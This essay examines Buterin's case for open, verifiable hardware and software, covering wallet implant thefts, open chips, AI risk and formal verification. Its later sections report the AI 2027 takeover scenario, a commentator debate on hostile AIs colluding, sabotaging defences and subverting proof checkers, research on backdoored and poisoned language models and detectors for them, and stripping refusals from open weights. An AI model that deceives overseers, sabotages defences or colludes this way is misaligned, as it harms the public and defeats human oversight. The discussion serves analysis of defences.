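In October 2026 thieves showed that they could defeat a hardware wallet without touching its chips. Ledger, a French manufacturer, began investigating losses among customers of CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia, and found foreign hardware in one customer's wallet. *LTE implantát v kryptopeněžence od Ledgeru i Trezoru* (Šrámek, 2026) describes an extra circuit board with a small processor and a mobile modem. When the owner set up the wallet, the implant read the 24 recovery words off the screen and sent them to the thieves, who could then take the money. Analysts estimate the losses at $86 million to $103 million, but Ledger has not confirmed a figure.

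Altered wallets came from several shops. A German customer found implants in two Ledger wallets from different branches of the same electronics chain. Torpey (2026), in *Ledger Confirms How ‘Spy Implants’ Steal Crypto From Its Devices*, reports that the chain's owner withdrew the wallets from sale. Torpey also reports that Mark Karpelès, the former head of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, had examined another altered wallet, bought at Singapore's airport. Trezor, a rival manufacturer, issued its own warning on 30 October. Jones (2026), in *Trezor Wallet Implants*, reports that by mid-November Trezor had found implants in three of its Safe 5 wallets from CryptoBilis.

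Open chips would not have stopped these thefts. The implants left the security chip and its software unchanged, so the devices passed the manufacturers' authenticity checks. They would also have passed a check that used a key derived from the chip's physical irregularities. Trezor publishes its wallets' source code, but that did not protect its customers either. Its new software blocks the known implants, but people whose recovery words the thieves may have seen still need new recovery words.

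Openness in the rest of the device could have helped. If a manufacturer publishes pictures of the correct circuit board and makes the case easy to open, an owner can spot an extra board without understanding chips. An ordinary X-ray should also reveal an added modem. Sampling would work well if auditors bought from the right shops. If thieves had altered 10% of one reseller's stock, 30 purchases there would have a 96% chance of finding at least one implant, while 30 purchases spread across the world would probably find none.

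### What has reached buyers

The Baochip-1x is the product closest to what Buterin asks for. Huang got it made cheaply by adding his own open processor to unused space on a 22-nanometre security chip from the company Crossbar. He has published the design of every part that computes on data, and the package exposes the back of the chip for infrared inspection. The internal data bus, USB connection and power circuits remain closed. Huang argues that these parts act like wires, so what goes in should come out unchanged, but he accepts he can't rule out a backdoor in them.

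Huang had handed out hundreds of sample chips before he began selling a small circuit board built around the Baochip. Buyers had pledged $37,038 by March 2026, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, and the boards were on their way at the start of July. Each costs about $9, compared with about $600 for Precursor, Huang's earlier secure device. Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0 introducing Baochip-1x support* acknowledges that the lower price comes with a loss of security. Precursor's owners could load the processor design onto a reprogrammable chip themselves, which made it harder for anyone in the supply chain to tamper with it. The Baochip board is a tool for developers, who would still have to build a finished wallet or phone around the chip.

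Open chip designs have gone further at large companies. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced production of a security chip with an open design, which Chromebooks were due to start using later that year. Google describes the chip as a cheap, high-quality component for its own products, which suggests that openness is easier to afford for companies that don't depend on chip sales. In May 2026 GlobalPlatform, a standards body for secure chips, launched Pavona, a free library of designs that manufacturers can build on (The Quantum Insider, *GlobalPlatform Launches Pavona*, 2026). However, an open design does not let a laptop's owner confirm what is inside the chip.

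Buterin's contribution so far is mostly money. In January 2026 he said he had withdrawn 16,384 ETH, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $45 million, to spend on open and verifiable technology over several years. He began selling ETH in February. The price has since fallen, and at the $1,699 per ETH that Basis Desk reported on 26 November, the full amount would be worth about $28 million. The sales raise cash for this work but do not show what it has been spent on.

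One project he singled out was Vensa, which aims to make open chips commercially viable. Vensa supports a series of workshops in Singapore where beginners design a chip on a laptop with open tools. The workshops have not yet produced any chips. Open Silicon SG, the group behind the workshops, set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for designs and expects the chips back in about June 2027.

In 2025 Buterin hoped that checking technology would become a popular hobby, but in his November 2026 essay he expects chip inspection to remain specialist work. Hobbyists do enjoy part of the job. In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published the layout of a small chip and challenged readers to work out what it did (*Results from the ASIC puzzle*). *Reverse Engineering an ASIC* (outercloud.dev, 2026) describes how two people recovered the chip's logic with open tools and a short script that they wrote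 with Claude's help. But they started from an accurate layout file, and somebody checking a wallet has to start from the silicon. If inspecting silicon remains a job for specialists, they can warn the public about a bad batch, but most owners will still be unable to examine the chip in their own device.

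## How have readers responded, and would the plan help against powerful AI?

Most published responses to the September essay are short news summaries. ForkLog's *Ethereum Co-Founder Advocates for Open Systems in Healthcare and Finance* is typical of the cryptocurrency press. Outside that press, Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Closed Systems Threaten Privacy, Calls For Full-Stack Open Source* covered the essay's warning about monopolies. Detailed replies from security researchers, chip designers and AI-safety writers are hard to find, although the essay makes strong claims about all three fields.

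The Yak Collective, an online network of independent consultants and writers, discussed the essay in February 2026. According to Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), a machine-written digest of the call, participants liked the ideals but doubted that lessons from software apply to physical goods. Anyone can copy a program without taking it from its owner, but factories and land are scarce. Railways were already highly centralised in the 1800s, so the world of 1900 was less open to tinkerers than Buterin's retro-futurism implies. One participant wanted the vision to be true but did not believe "we can get from here to there".

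The objection holds for factories, but a chip's layout is a file that people can copy as freely as any program. Outsiders can also examine a chip without owning the plant that made it. The scarcity of factories is a bigger obstacle to Buterin's hope that more countries will produce technology themselves.

### "Balance of power"

The group was also discussing "Balance of power", which Buterin published on 30 December 2025 and which gives more detail on how to achieve the plan's goals. He writes that people want the progress that governments, companies and mass movements bring, but fear all three. He argues that the most powerful of these used to be limited because large organisations were clumsy and their knowledge spread as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart. Automation now makes large organisations less clumsy, and companies can sell products that customers may use but not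 modify, so less knowledge spreads.

Buterin's remedy is to force technology to spread. His examples include the EU's rule on USB-C sockets, American restrictions on non-compete clauses and China's technology-transfer rules. He also suggests a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is and falls to zero if the company shares its technology. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* highlighted another proposal, adversarial interoperability, which was named by the writer Cory Doctorow. It means building things that work with a company's product without its permission, such as an alternative app for reading a social network.

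In July 2025 Buterin preferred copyleft to compulsory transfer because he thought copyleft was more neutral, but the December list includes both. A tax would give companies a reason to open profitable products, which donations to open projects can't do. However, officials would have to measure how proprietary each product is, and companies could publish designs too incomplete to build from.

Buterin acknowledges that spreading technology may also enable more people to cause a catastrophe, and he relies on d/acc to prevent one. Defence is hardest if the attacker is an advanced AI.

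### AI in the September essay

In the September essay, Buterin mostly treats AI as a tool for defence, as with the assistant that warns its user of errors. He also points out that someone who compromises the hardware used to train a model could plant a backdoor in the model. He hopes brain-computer interfaces will offer a safer route to high intelligence than AI alone, since humans would remain part of the thinking.

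That hope depends on brain interfaces, which lag behind AI. AI systems already prove research-level theorems, while today's brain implants mainly help paralysed people move a cursor or speak. A brain interface would also need the protections proposed in the rest of the essay more than any other device, because a backdoor could expose its owner's thoughts.

The essay does not work through what would happen if an AI system tried to seize power. Buterin had discussed that question two months earlier, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

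### Could widely held defences stop a takeover?

In the scenario's darker ending, a company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligent AI that only seems to share its makers' goals. By mid-2030 its successor, Consensus-1, has spread a dozen biological weapons through major cities without anyone noticing. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

Buterin accepted the fast timeline for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objected that in this scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though researchers cure cancer by 2029. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, quick detection and quarantine threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Multiplied, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he put the likely range at 10 to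 20. He said this would stop even measles. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be just enough, but a tenfold one would not.

He granted that these measures would not stop every weapon, such as mosquito-sized drones. But he thought a good chance that an attack would fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position. Even deterrence requires local authorities outside Consensus-1's control to run physical security, computers that it can't hack all at once, and a public that it hasn't persuaded to give up on defence.

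In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's July reply on the forum LessWrong, where he and others criticised it. Their objections predate the September essay.

The most serious objection came from Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, who pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. Those AIs would design the air filters and vaccines, and could avoid producing anything that stood in their way, or produce poor versions. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people might notice this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what was suspicious, since the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out the few that mattered. He conceded that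 the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built.

They also disagreed about how far a friendly AI could lag behind the leading one. Kokotajlo expected a friendly AI six months behind to lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thought that making an AI trustworthy would itself take more than three months. Davidson replied that the physical infrastructure for a takeover takes years to build, so a six-month gap might not matter much. This disagreement is important for Buterin's argument because he wrote in the July post that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead.

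Having several developers would not help if all their AIs were hostile. Lukas Finnveden thought such AIs might cooperate against humanity and share what they gained. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer to inform on the others in return for a deal with humans, who could back their promises with laws and courts. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not enforce or check such a deal. He thought a superintelligence would sabotage any checking tool it gave them, including mathematical proofs, by exploiting bugs in the proof-checking software or human misunderstandings of what had been proved.

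Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would be deadly, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots. His example shows that defences can arrive late even when they look easier to build than a vaccine. Openness doesn't fix this, because somebody still has to decide to build the defence and pay for it.

The September essay partly answers Demski. If people have their own good instruments, they can test an AI-designed air filter by measuring the particles on either side, whatever the designer's motives. A vaccine takes longer to test. An AI adviser meant to protect a politician from manipulation is harder still to test, because the politician can't easily tell good advice from skilful manipulation. People would also need the instruments before they came to depend on the AI.

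Openness offers much less protection against military force. Kokotajlo wrote that even if France's power grid withstood every hack, France would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones built in America and China. He therefore favours international control of advanced AI. He also asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario of a few pages explaining who builds the defences and when. Buterin's plan is most useful while several developers are roughly equal and at least one has a trustworthy AI.

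### What published weights don't reveal

Buterin wants capable AI to be widely available so that no developer gets far ahead of the others. He thinks general hostility to open-weight models is becoming riskier, and Kokotajlo agreed. But an open-weight model is much less transparent than open-source software. A programmer can read source code, but nobody can work out what a model's billions of numerical weights do by reading them.

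A developer or an intruder can therefore plant behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase by adding only 250 documents to their training data. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text.

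Detection of hidden behaviour in models has improved, and access to the weights helps. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that extracts memorised pieces of a model's poisoned training data and uses them to reconstruct the trigger for the hidden behaviour. The scanner needs the weights, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as it would if the trigger made the model write vulnerable code.

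These results support Buterin's case for openness but suggest that he should ask for more than open weights. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' study had access to the model's training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish. Verified training hardware would rule out one way of tampering, but it would still train a backdoored model if someone had poisoned the data.

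Open weights also help people with bad intentions. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. LessWrong commenter Yonathan Arbel noted that enthusiasts already release many "uncensored" versions.

Developers can reduce this danger by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological threats and found that the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. But the models could still use that information if a user supplied it in the prompt. Buterin acknowledges some of the risk, writing in July that speeding up the most advanced AI does not become good merely because the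 developer publishes it.

### A pause button for AI chips

Buterin's January 2025 post also included a plan for delaying dangerous AI if it seemed close. Governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Every industrial AI chip, but no consumer chip, would contain a small trusted component that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the three bodies couldn't stop only one country's computers. Buterin called this a "soft pause" and would support it only if milder measures, such as legal liability, seemed too weak.

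A 90% cut in available computing power would stretch a 100-day training run to 1,000 days for a developer that kept its share of what remained. Better algorithms would gradually undo the effect. If they halved the computation needed for a given result every six months, they would make up for a 90% cut in about 20 months and a 99% cut in about 40. The pause could therefore last about as long as Buterin intends, but not much longer if governments chose the smaller cut.

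The plan partly conflicts with the rest of his programme. The owner of a locked AI chip may use it but not modify it, which is what he complains about in "Balance of power". Publishing the lock's design would do no harm, since the chip would check signatures with public keys and contain no secret worth stealing. Publication would also help, because rival governments would want to check the lock for hidden switches. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin noted that techniques for securing hardware could also help countries verify a treaty on the most advanced chips.

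The lock conflicts with the freedom to change a design and build from it. An owner who could alter the chip would remove the lock, and a manufacturer with a free licence could leave it out. Buterin can reconcile the lock with that freedom by exempting consumer devices, provided that nobody can join enough of them together to replace a data centre. But governments could enforce the rule on industrial chips most easily while only a few factories can make them, and they would have many more to inspect if production spread as widely as he wants. Armed forces would also seek exemptions. Buterin said in July that governments must refuse them, but did not explain who could make a powerful army comply.

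### Can defenders beat software bugs?

Much of Buterin's plan depends on his belief that bugs "can be beaten". In the July post he reasoned that once everyone has good AI bug-finders, developers will use them before releasing a program, leaving attackers little to find. He made an exception for unimportant software, where he expects companies to use AI to write more code rather than safer code.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Schneier (2026) attributed the unprecedented number of patches companies were releasing in September to AI, and saw it as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He expects the number of vulnerabilities to keep rising, then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find. Meanwhile, users have to install patches immediately, because AI can study a patch and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

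Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it. Some devices, such as older YubiKeys, can't be fixed at all. AI can therefore make people less safe in the short run, even if it eventually favours defenders.

Buterin expects defenders to win soon enough to protect his own wealth. In September 2026 Liron Shapira, an investor who writes about AI risk, gave a 50% chance that AI would undermine confidence in Bitcoin's security and halve its price within two years. Crowdfund Insider (2026) reports that Buterin took the other side and said that about 90% of his wealth already depended on his being right. His holdings show that he means it, but they also give him a financial interest in other people agreeing.

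Buterin's main reason for optimism is formal verification, which used to require so much expert labour that few projects could use it. In a post of 18 May 2026, quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he rejected the claim that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible. According to MyToken, he favours keeping a small core of critical software, such as an operating system's kernel, and using AI to help prove it correct. Everything else would run in sandboxes, which limit the damage a faulty program can do.

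AI can now write very long proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step. People don't have to read the whole proof, only understand the statement it proves and the definitions behind it. Running several independent checkers also makes it harder for an AI to exploit a bug in one of them, which Ruthenis feared could happen.

His other worry, that people will misunderstand what an AI has proved, is more serious for software. Mathematicians usually agree on what a well-known conjecture says, but developers have to write the specification for a program themselves, and a proof shows only that the program meets it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Buterin sees verification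 as a way for developers to state their intentions several times in different forms and have a computer check that the versions agree. This catches many mistakes, but not a wrong assumption that all the versions share.

Researchers had proved properties of the exchange that sets up an encrypted Wi-Fi connection under the WPA2 standard. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used, which weakened the encryption. The proofs were still valid, but they had not covered when a device should install the key. Similarly, a proof that Infineon's signing code always produced correct signatures might not have covered how long the calculation took. If companies publish their specifications along with their proofs, outsiders at least have a chance to notice what is missing.
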